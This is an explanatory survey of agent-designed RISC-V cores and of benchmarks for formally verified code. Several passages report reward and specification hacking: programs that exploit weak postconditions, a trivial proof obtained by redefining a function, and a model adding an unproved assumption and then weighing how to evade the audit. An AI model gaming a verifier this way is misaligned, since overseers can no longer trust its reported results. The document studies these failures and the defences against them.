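An earlier project shows why that independence matters. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) had an agent design two simple processors under human supervision. The agent's own testbench compared them with a Python model of the instruction set. At one stage the core failed because the decoder and the execution unit used different encodings for the same instructions. Mohammed fixed this by generating the circuit and the tests from a single table of encodings. This makes the parts agree, but if the table is wrong, the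 core and its tests will share the error. Comparing the core with Spike would expose the error, because other people wrote Spike from the manual.

Nobody had manufactured VerCore when Tom's Hardware published *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* in spring 2026. Verkor planned to release the design files and show a version on an FPGA, a chip that can be reconfigured to act as another circuit. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so a manufacturer would have to redo the physical design before building it. Hsu's agent reached 1.50 GHz in the same process model, but its core cannot multiply.

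### Speed that the reference leaves open

Krishna and colleagues found that the agent sometimes built a much slower core if the requirements did not limit the cycles per instruction. The slower cores lost time on branches and on forwarding, which passes a result straight to the next instruction before it reaches the register file. Consider these two instructions:

```
add x5, x6, x7
sub x8, x5, x9
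```

With forwarding, the subtraction can follow one cycle behind the addition, whereas a simple five-stage core without it may have to wait three extra cycles for x5. If one instruction in four waits this long, the average rises from 1 to 1.75 cycles per instruction. Both cores pass because Spike's log is the same for each.

Once the requirements included the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent tested it by adding a cycle counter to its testbench and dividing the count by the number of instructions in Spike's trace.

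Such a test can reveal only the faults that its program triggers. After Itoh and Kadomoto's agents improved the branch prediction of their core, it used fewer cycles over ten CoreMark iterations but 10% more over 8,000. At iteration 238, the core entered a slower state and never left it. A load instruction had run too early, and a predictor then made it wait for older stores. Because the load never ran early again, the predictor never received the signal that would have corrected it. The fault slowed the core without changing any result, so comparison with an instruction-set model could not have exposed it. The team found the slowdown by running the core on an FPGA, and a full-length simulation confirmed it more than three hours later.

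Area and power are just as open, and so is whether an instruction's duration reveals secret data, which a later section covers.

### BLOOM

VerCore is simple by current standards. Faster processors execute instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs are ready and putting the results back in program order at retirement. The Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine (BOOM) is an open RISC-V core of this type, which researchers have developed for more than a decade. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol improve BOOM for just under a month. The resulting core, BLOOM, runs the integer programs of the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark 2.34 times as fast as BOOM, with 85% more instructions completed per cycle and an estimated clock rate 27% higher.

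The agents did not have to match BOOM cycle by cycle, which would have ruled out any improvement. Each new version had to pass three levels of tests:

- a set of short RISC-V unit tests;
- 128 excerpts from SPEC, with fewer than 4 billion instructions in all;
- for the final design, the full SPEC programs on an FPGA-based simulator, with 30 trillion instructions.

Cui and colleagues' evidence is that the programs ran to completion and gave the right results. They describe no instruction-by-instruction comparison with Spike and no proof. Running programs this way can miss errors that don't affect the output, and errors that do affect it may not show up until billions of instructions later.

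The full run was still worth doing because it exposed a few complex bugs, which the agents needed human guidance to fix. The shorter tests had apparently missed these bugs, even though the excerpts alone contain far more instructions than a typical testbench executes.

The agents in BLOOM's evaluation could neither see nor change the tests, which gives it one clear advantage over VerCore's. Cui and colleagues added this restriction to stop agents from exploiting quirks in the evaluation. Design Conductor wrote its own testbench for VerCore, so a mistake in the testbench could have hidden a mistake in the core.

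| Core | Reference | What had to match | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Spike | Registers and memory transactions | MD5, CoreMark and others |
| Hsu, simple core | Spike | Number of instructions | 40 standard tests |
| Hsu, pipelined core | Hsu's simple core | Program counter | The same 40 tests |
| Itoh and Kadomoto | Python model | Program counter and register writes | Tests aimed at specific features |
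| Mohammed | Python model in the agent's testbench | Registers and memory | Tests by the agent |
| BLOOM | Expected results of the programs | Results of the programs | Unit tests and SPEC |

BLOOM also shows how agents use design choices that a functional reference doesn't constrain. At first the loop rewarded only instructions per cycle. One version executed 74% more instructions per cycle than BOOM, but its longest signal path became 2.5 times as long. That path limits the clock speed, so the core would have been about 30% slower overall. After the team changed the goal to running time, the agents accepted slightly fewer instructions per cycle in exchange for a much faster clock.

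The new goal depended on one manufacturing process, the open 130-nanometre technology that the agents could measure. In a commercial 16-nanometre process, whose data the team could not show to the agents, BLOOM's longest path is 14% longer than BOOM's. If the work per cycle stays the same, the speed-up in the 16-nanometre process is about 1.6 times instead of 2.34 times.

### A processor generated from examples

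In 2023, before these agents existed, Chinese researchers generated a RISC-V core from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a language model or a written description. Their method builds a large logical function as a graph and refines it where the examples require. According to TechPowerUp, the core went into production on a 65-nanometre process and runs at 300 MHz. Tom's Hardware is therefore wrong that no AI-designed chip exists in silicon. Itoh and Kadomoto mention another exception, a processor from the ChatCPU project.

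The researchers report an accuracy above 99.99999999999% for their method, which they liken to Intel's standard. Accuracy here means the share of inputs for which the generated logic gives the right output, so this figure allows up to one error in 10^13 inputs. A block of logic with 64 input bits could reach that accuracy and still be wrong on 1.8 million of its 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. If the errors occurred at random and the core used this logic once per clock cycle, it would make a mistake about every nine hours.

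The accuracy figure of 13 nines is a lower bound, so the finished core may contain no errors, but the figure does not rule out a fault in a rare case. Because real programs do not use random inputs, such a fault could stay hidden for years or occur every time a certain program runs. An equivalence proof would rule it out.

### What one successful run can show

A single demonstration proves that something is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works, because one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100% (95% confidence interval). Krishna and colleagues do not report how many runs failed. Hsu comes closest to reporting a failure rate, with an earlier series of ten runs that all ended in a layout without rule violations, although the agent introduced an average of 2.8 bugs per run in the circuit description along the way. Itoh and Kadomoto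 recorded 29 candidate designs, which led to three adopted changes.

Developers choose which demonstrations to report. In the follow-up paper *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say they tried the newer system on many design tasks, and they present four. Verkor sells this technology and keeps the agent's internal design secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. They can still test a published core, and running riscv-formal on VerCore would provide evidence independent of the agent's testbench and the company's account.

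Some engineers objected that the underlying models had probably seen open RISC-V cores in training. Krishna and colleagues dismiss this as "a specious point". Such exposure would not make VerCore less correct, but the possibility limits what VerCore's success implies for circuits without public examples. The follow-up partly addresses the objection with an accelerator for TurboQuant, a recent method of compressing a language model's working memory, because the team knew of no existing hardware for it.

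The new task also had no reference as exact as an instruction set. The accelerator rounds differently from the Python program that served as its reference, so small mismatches were normal, and the agent had to trace each one to its cause. Most came from acceptable reductions in precision, but one came from a bug in the unit that computes exponentials, where the approximation was too inaccurate for some negative inputs.

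## Benchmarks of programs proved against a formal specification

Few programs have a reference as detailed as an instruction set. For other programs, someone can write a formal specification of the result and require a proof that the code meets it. In the largest benchmark of 2025, the best single models met this requirement on 18% to 68% of the tasks, depending on the language. By autumn 2026, models could prove nearly all the short programs in such benchmarks, and most of the remaining failures came from large code bases.

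### A Dafny program and its loop invariants

The first section's example, finding the largest element, looks like this in Dafny:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
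    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no element is larger than `m` and that `m` is one of the elements. The `invariant` lines belong to the proof and have no effect when the program runs.

Dafny reasons about the loop only through its invariants, and checks the following:

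- The invariants hold before the first pass. At that point `i` is 1, and `m` is the only element examined so far.
- Each pass preserves them. If `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements, comparing it with `a[i]` gives the largest of the first `i + 1`.
- They imply the postcondition when the loop ends. By then `i` equals `a.Length`, so the facts about the first `i` elements apply to the whole array.

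Without the last invariant, Dafny would reject the program even though the code is still correct. Longer programs also need lemmas, which are separately proved facts that the main proof can use.

### What the model has to write

Benchmarks differ in how much of the specification, code and proof the model receives. It may receive the specification and have to write the code and proof, a task known as vericoding. It may also receive the code and have to write only the invariants and lemmas. In the most demanding version, the model receives only an English description, such as "return the largest element", and has to write the specification, code and proof.

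A proof is less informative when the model also writes the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains that the proof then shows only that the program meets the model's own specification, which may be weak. A benchmark of this kind therefore has to check the specification separately.

### The vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They adapted many from existing programming benchmarks and used language models to translate tasks between the languages. Nine models then wrote code and proofs. Each model had five attempts for most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after a failure.

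| Language | Tasks scored | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The widely quoted figures of 82.2%, 44.2% and 26.8% are combined results for nine models, which together made up to 45 attempts on most tasks. The figures cover 6,861 of the 12,504 tasks, because the team removed specifications that failed quality checks and separately scored 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

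Bursuc and colleagues offer several reasons for the differences between languages. Dafny's integers have no size limit, whereas Verus works with Rust's machine integers, so a proof must also rule out overflow. Verus is also newer, and models have had less of it in their training data. In Lean, the model has to construct more of the proof itself, and most of the Lean it was trained on is mathematics. People who write Lean proofs see what remains to be proved after every step, but the models got such feedback only five times per task.

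The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. One group of about 600 specifications, based on the numerical library NumPy, had a success rate of 77.9% in Dafny but 7.6% in Lean, where the specifications relied on a recently added feature. Without this group, the overall success rate in Lean would be about 33%.

Solving a task means less when its specification is too weak, as roughly 9% were in a sample of solved tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for verified Dafny programs. Their reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because they learned to exploit weak specifications.

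Bursuc and colleagues also reran DafnyBench, an older benchmark of 782 programs in which the model is given the code and supplies the missing annotations. They report that the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the first figure is for one model in 2024 and the second is for several models combined in 2025. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%.

### AlgoVeri

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks in all three languages, with equivalent specifications of 77 classical algorithms. Many of the proofs need invariants about a whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for instance, it is fairly easy to prove that one rotation keeps the elements in order, but much harder to prove that a complete insertion keeps the tree balanced.

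Any correct sorting algorithm satisfies a specification of sorting, so a language model also judged whether each verified program used the requested algorithm. This check also removed programs that bypassed the verifier, for example by assuming a contradiction.

| Model and check | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, verified | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, both checks | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
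| GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, both checks | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny is still the easiest language when the tasks are the same, but the order of Verus and Lean depends on the model. In Dafny, models mostly had to fix their logic, while in Verus they often failed to write valid syntax, and in Lean they sometimes used lemmas that do not exist. Lean may also be at a disadvantage because some of the equivalent specifications are not written the way a Lean user would write them.

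Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks inflated the earlier vericoding scores. Part of the gap exists because the 82.2% figure combines results from nine models, while each AlgoVeri score is for one model. But the best single model in the earlier study solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks with five attempts. The newer models in AlgoVeri reached only about 43% when allowed eight or 15 rounds of repairs, so AlgoVeri's tasks are harder.

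### VeriContest

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, scored specifications, code and proofs separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. Each problem has a Verus specification reviewed by experts, a program that the contest site accepted, and a proof. The median program has 33 lines and its proof 94. Of ten models, GPT-5.5 did best on all four of these tasks:

| Task | The model receives | Check | GPT-5.5, one attempt |
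|---|---|---|---|
| Code | English description | Tests | 97.51% |
| Specification | English description | Comparison with the experts' specification | 57.16% |
| Proof | Specification and code | Verus | 13.82% |
| All three | English description | All of the above | 6.76% |

The 97.51% comes from tests, so it does not mean that GPT-5.5 could prove its programs correct. If success on the three separate tasks were independent, the model would complete all three about 7.7% of the time, close to the actual 6.76%.

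GPT-5.5's score fell to 77.44% when it had to write code from the formal specification alone, without the English description. One common mistake was to write program code using types that Verus allows only in specifications.

#### Testing a postcondition with Post2Exe

Xie and colleagues check postconditions with Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects a proposed output. For `Max`, this program would take an array and a number and check whether both `ensures` lines hold. Given the array 3, 1, 2, it should accept 3 and reject 2 and 4. If the specification's author had forgotten the second line, the program would accept 4, which would reveal the omission.

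The correct outputs come from the verified reference programs. The team produced wrong outputs by running deliberately faulty versions of these programs and by altering correct outputs directly. This is mutation testing applied to a specification instead of a testbench. The median problem has about 270 correct outputs and 2,610 wrong ones.

Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions. It found 60 that accepted a wrong output, and the team had those postconditions repaired. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition did not exclude other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8.

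The tool also scores the postconditions that models write, and experts compare by hand any that it cannot translate. The tool only tests postconditions on a sample of outputs, so one that accepts wrong outputs can still pass if none of those outputs are in the sample. For preconditions, which are simpler, the benchmark requires proofs that the model's version and the experts' version imply each other.

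### Proofs by the models of autumn 2026

GPT-5.5 had a low proof score partly because it was allowed only one attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, it proved 20.5% within ten independent attempts, and 48.5% when it could use Verus's error messages to repair a failed proof up to ten times.

Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. The system translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean, where the specification becomes one or more theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Agents could submit each proof for checking up to 40 times, but no proof needed more than seven.

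These proofs depend on an accurate translation. The benchmark's test suites confirmed 658 of the restated specifications. The team checked 211 others and found no errors, which leaves 138 without an individual check. The translated programs also matched the Rust originals on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems.

Serbanuta and colleagues then gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them, but nobody had written Lean proofs for these theorems before. The team did not repeat the other tasks, so the scores of 57.16% for specifications and 6.76% for all three steps apply only to GPT-5.5.

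Models can also solve all or nearly all of the tasks in other benchmarks with short tasks. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 99 or 100 of the 100 verification tasks in Lean, depending on its effort setting. The software around a model can matter more than the model's version. With the same proof system, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100 tasks through OpenAI's Codex and 67 through OpenCode, another coding program.

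### Vero and whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moves from single functions to whole repositories. It contains 43 projects translated into Lean, 30 from Python and 13 from Dafny, Verus or Coq, with a total of 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications. An agent solves a repository only if it proves every specification. The agent also writes the code in one version of the task and receives a reference implementation in the other.

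With 90 minutes per repository, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting solved 27 of the 43 repositories when it wrote the code and 25 when it was given the code. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight when it wrote the code and ten when it was given the code. There were ten repositories that no model solved in either version. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications when it wrote the code, but the ones it could not prove tended to share a missing invariant.

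For a smart contract called `piggybank`, all eight runs proved the same 17 of 23 specifications and failed on the other six. The 17 describe a single call, for example that inserting a negative amount fails. The six describe every state the contract can reach, so proving them requires a fact that holds after any sequence of calls, similar to a loop invariant. None of the agents found this fact.

Agents can make a proof easier by writing the code themselves. In five cases, they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 for the reference code.

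The scores also depend on which proofs the grader accepts. For the text encoding Base58, GPT-5.5 failed 28 of 53 specifications because it used a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler instead of its kernel. In a more serious case during development, one submission defined a shortest-path function as "whatever answer the specification requires" and attached a real algorithm to run in its place. The proof was trivial and did not cover the algorithm, although the algorithm's outputs matched the reference's on 20,440 graphs. The grader now rejects the Lean feature that allows this.

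#### Proofs that the benchmark is wrong

An agent may also fail because nobody could succeed. Vero expresses each specification as a condition on an arbitrary implementation, so an agent can state and prove in Lean that no implementation meets it. The benchmark's audit mechanism accepts proofs of three kinds of error:

- The reference implementation fails at least one specification.
- No implementation can meet a particular specification.
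- Some specifications contradict each other, though an implementation could meet each one alone.

A reference implementation of `Max` that returns the first element would return 1 instead of 2 on the list 1, 2. Without a precondition that excludes the empty list, no program can satisfy the specification, because the empty list has no element to return. Requirements to return both the largest and the smallest element would conflict on the list 1, 2.

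During the benchmark's development, the mechanism exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. It cannot detect weak specifications, because many implementations satisfy them. Post2Exe tests for weak specifications, but only by trying samples of wrong outputs.

#### Taking lemmas away

In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) examined how much help a model needs to complete a proof. They removed progressively more of the existing proofs from six verified Rust projects. At the easiest level, one lemma is missing its proof. At the hardest, the agent has to prove the target without any of the original lemmas. Even a function that checks whether a list is sorted and contains no value more than twice originally relied on 17 lemmas.

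With a budget of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol solved the hardest level for 52 of 60 targets, but it could reliably solve only an estimated 35% of all levels. The two results are compatible because the failures were concentrated in long targets, and a few targets have most of the levels. The longest targets in three of the projects account for 1,345 of the sample's 2,784 levels.

VeruSAGE-Bench, an earlier benchmark, supplies the lemmas that each proof uses. Its 849 tasks come from operating-system kernels, storage systems and distributed systems, according to Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard*. Silva and colleagues report that the older Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of them. A model may therefore score highly on real systems code without having to find the lemmas itself.

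### Low-level systems code

Models have also written proofs about complete systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Their theorem covers the compiled kernel running on the Sail model of RISC-V, a kind of reference also used to check processors. Under this theorem, for example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of errors.

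The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The two researchers designed the overall approach and much of the intermediate specification. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the Sail model itself. The theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that xv6 does respond when run.

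Other projects prove narrower properties of widely used code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) gives the length of the proofs in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Such proofs can rule out certain kinds of attack without showing that a library computes the right answers.

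Cryptography has more complete specifications. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes proofs for an elliptic-curve library that the messaging app Signal uses and for an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. The AI system checked the ChaCha20 implementation against a formal version of the internet standard RFC 8439. It did not change the executable code. People supplied the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts.

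Sometimes code has to be rewritten before a verifier can handle it. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved that parts of a common decompression library are memory-safe, and people approved every change to the specifications. The proof for the main decoding function is 183,268 lines long. It covers a rewritten version of the function because the verifier does not support the original's unusual control flow.

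In all these projects the code already existed, but *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote both the code and the proofs in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the programming language Ada. The resulting software runs without an operating system and includes cryptographic functions and a client for TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. The proofs ruled out memory errors and other run-time faults but did not catch every defect. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a key-derivation routine with transposed data passed every proof obligation.

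## Audits of what accepted proofs establish

A verifier accepts a program once every proof obligation holds, however few obligations there are. Dafny checks that a program terminates and stays within array bounds even if nobody has specified the result, so a program without a postcondition can pass. In 2025 and 2026, several teams re-examined accepted programs and their specifications and found that many of the proofs established little about the output.

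### Three questions about an accepted program

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, break the claim that a program is verified into three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the program's postcondition refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

The question about the postcondition arises because some systems keep the specification and the code in separate files. To answer it, the team wrote a simple test called the ensures-binding gate. A method passes if at least one of its `ensures` clauses names a predicate or function from the specification file. The gate scans only the text's structure, which takes less than ten milliseconds.

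Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification file contains a correct predicate called `MaxCorrect`. If the method has no `ensures` clause, Dafny proves nothing about the result and accepts any body that terminates safely. The predicate goes unused, and the gate rejects the method.

The gate cannot tell whether the predicate itself is any good. In another of the team's examples, `MaxCorrect` accepts every non-negative result. In essence, the program looks like this:

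```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], this method returns 0 instead of 7. Dafny only has to prove that 0 ≥ 0, which is true for every list, so it accepts the program. The gate accepts it too, because the `ensures` clause names `MaxCorrect`. Post2Exe, VeriContest's tool for running postconditions on sample outputs, can show that the postcondition accepts the wrong answer 0.

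This predicate also rejects right answers. The largest element of [−5, −3] is −3, which is negative, so Dafny would refuse a correct program.

### Accepted programs without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a 2025 system by Li and colleagues, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and then translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three sets of exercises.

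| Benchmark | Programs | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example, which comes from Li and colleagues, has a method without a postcondition and a main program full of statements such as this one:

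```dafny
expect Max([5, 3, 7]) == 7;
```

During verification, Dafny assumes that an `expect` statement holds, and it checks the statement only when the program runs. The model copied the `expect` format, so most of its proofs covered termination, array bounds and similar safety conditions. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate, not Li and colleagues' system. They tried only one model and did not vary the prompt, so they cannot separate the model's influence from the prompt's.

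Of the 1,625 HumanEval programs that Dafny accepted, 1,519 passed the benchmark's usual tests. The other 106 failed despite their accepted proofs, and the number of failures rose to 355 under the stricter HumanEval+ tests.

The 1.9% figure is less reliable than the 94.7%, because a useful postcondition can fail the gate. The `Max` program in the previous section has two `ensures` clauses that together allow only one output, but the gate would reject this postcondition because it names no separate predicate. The gate would also accept a predicate that is always true, as long as some clause mentions it.

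On HumanEval, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of those without one. The other two benchmarks showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The model chose when to write a postcondition and may have done so more often on harder problems, so these gaps do not show that writing one harms the code.

### Proofs against specifications that a model wrote

Vempaty and colleagues also built VCG, a system in which separate agents plan a program, write its specification, write the code and complete the proof. VCG enforces the gate, so all 18,008 of its verified components refer to a specification. When it produces Rust, every component of a fully verified program has a proof.

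Some of these programs still failed hidden tests. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 short problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed (11.48%). On the 687 VeriContest problems that come from LeetCode, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

An incomplete specification is an obvious possible cause of the failures, but Vempaty and colleagues list others. The translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that passes inputs to the program, or the tests themselves could contain an error. A correct program could also exceed a resource limit. The team did not sort the failures by cause, so neither percentage measures the rate of bad specifications.

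VeriContest's own checks of preconditions and postconditions offer more direct evidence. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed both checks. The other 781 failed at least one. Not all of their specifications are weak, since a precondition has to be provably equivalent to the experts' version and may fail over a harmless difference. Even so, the checks revealed a much larger discrepancy than the hidden tests did, because a correct program can have a specification that incorrect programs would also satisfy.

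### Specification hacking in training

Weak specifications do more damage when a model trains on them, because training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny tasks adapted from programming exercises. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It received nothing if it altered the conditions in the given specification or contained certain commands that bypass the proof.

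The model's average reward peaked at 0.581 on 265 held-out tasks. Because the reward includes partial credit, this means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then read some of them and found two ways the model had exploited the specifications.

In the Cowbell Packing task, the postcondition was just `result >= 0`, and the body of the model's program was the single line `result := 0;`. The faulty `MaxCorrect` has the same weakness. Other models similarly exploited KernelBench, whose test inputs were never negative.

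In a task called Farm-area, the specification contained the solution. It defined a function `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)` as a · b − a − b + 1 and required the program's result to equal that function's value. The model's program called the function.

Tan classes both cases as specification hacking, but only the Cowbell program is wrong. The Farm-area program returns exactly what its specification requires, and a programmer might reasonably write the same line. Farm-area is still a poor training task because the model learns nothing about how to find the formula.

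Tan does not report how often such hacking occurred. The analysis covered only five held-out tasks, whose outputs the training software had logged at each checkpoint. Tan also had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and leakage of the solution. Only 1,149 met the thresholds. Of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first experiment, 196 (29%) did, compared with 58% of the others. Some tasks were rejected only because they were too easy, so the share with exploitable specifications is probably well below the share rejected.

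| Training run | Tasks | Attempts per task | Best held-out result | Final held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | Original | One | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| 7B model | Filtered | One | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| 30B model | Filtered | Up to four, with Dafny's error messages | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The first two rows give average rewards, and the third gives the share of tasks verified. The filtered tasks are harder and come from more sources, so the drop after filtering does not measure the effect of hacking. Tan changed the model, the number of attempts and the reward together, so the later rise is hard to attribute to any one of them. Most of the verified programs in the last run passed on the first attempt, so the model rarely used the error messages to repair a failed proof.

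### Protecting the specification from the model

A model that cannot prove a program correct may instead change what it has to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes a training method with an audit that overrides the verifier. A program that verifies against the unchanged specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that alters the specification scores at most 0. A program that assumes something that needed proof scores −2 or lower, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

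In one training example, no output could satisfy the specification. The model worked this out and added an unproved assumption, and the verifier then reported that every obligation held. The audit penalized the program, and on its next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would escape detection. By the end of training, violations had fallen to near zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% of submissions on a benchmark of issues from real Python projects.

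The audit compares the submitted specification with the original, so it would not have caught the Cowbell program, which left a weak specification unchanged. When the model must write the specification, there is no original to compare it with. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives no reward for trivial conditions such as `ensures true`, which every program satisfies, and `requires false`, which excludes every input.

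Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, use similar checks without training the model. Their system makes up to 20 attempts at a program and accepts one only if it passes four checks:

1. Every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still present.
2. The program contains no `assume` statement or other construct that makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.
3. Dafny verifies the program.
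4. A language model that reviews the program finds no other trick.

The review by a language model checks for changes that the text comparison misses. For example, the clause `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)` looks the same if someone changes the definition of `MaxCorrect` to `true`. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) uses a fixed program instead of a language model to detect such changes. The program records the approved conditions and every definition they depend on, including those in libraries, and a user has to confirm any change.

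The rule about original clauses would also let a model add a precondition, and any program verifies with `requires false`. Breen and colleagues prevent this in their benchmark by forbidding all changes to the given specification.

#### Checking the quality of the specification

An unchanged specification can still misstate the problem, so Breen and colleagues also reviewed the specifications in their benchmark, which adapts 250 competition problems to Dafny. A language model flagged 14 of them (5.6%) as not matching their problems. One described a set of chosen objects as a list but did not forbid choosing the same object twice. The team corrected all 14.

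They also tried programs that return a constant or an empty result, and none passed verification on the 234 problems where the test applied. This test is easy to run and would have exposed the flaws in both the Cowbell specification and `MaxCorrect`, though a specification that rejects every constant can still accept other wrong answers.

AxDafny verified 56.4% of the tasks. The team ran the 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the competition's original tests; 38 passed and 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. None failed for a wrong answer, though a program that ran out of time might have given one if it had finished. This compares well with VCG, where a model wrote the specifications and some failures may have been wrong answers.

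*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter checks to specifications for 500 issues in real Python projects. Each specification had to reject the code from before the fix and most versions of the corrected code in which a small fault had been planted. Language models then tried to write a wrong program that the specification would accept, and looked for inputs on which it disagreed with the project's correct behaviour.

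The team also had Claude Opus 4.8 write its own specifications, and reports that 56% passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. The paper's other figures suggest a lower pass rate. For issues the model resolved, 51% of the specifications failed the audit, and for issues it did not resolve, 92% failed. If these figures cover the same specifications as the 56% figure, fewer than half passed.

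Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without help and 95.1% when it received a correct formal specification. Writing its own specification did not improve its results.

### The equivalence score

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, propose a test that needs no expert specification for comparison. Let P be a program's precondition, Q its postcondition, and f(x) its output for the input x. The program earns the equivalence score if Dafny proves both of these statements:

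- For every x that satisfies P(x), Q(x, f(x)) is true.
- For all x and y that satisfy P(x) and Q(x, y), y = f(x).

Ordinary verification proves that the program's output meets the postcondition. The added statement is that no other output meets it. If both are proved, the specification permits exactly one output for each valid input, and the program returns it. A benchmark's equivalence score is the percentage of its programs for which Dafny proves both statements.

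Zeng and colleagues give the example of a method that returns the larger of two integers but has only the postcondition `max >= a`. To test whether this determines the output, they generate another method, which in essence looks like this:

```dafny
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var allowed: int := *;
  assume allowed >= a;
  var actual := Max(a, b);
  assert allowed == actual;
}
```

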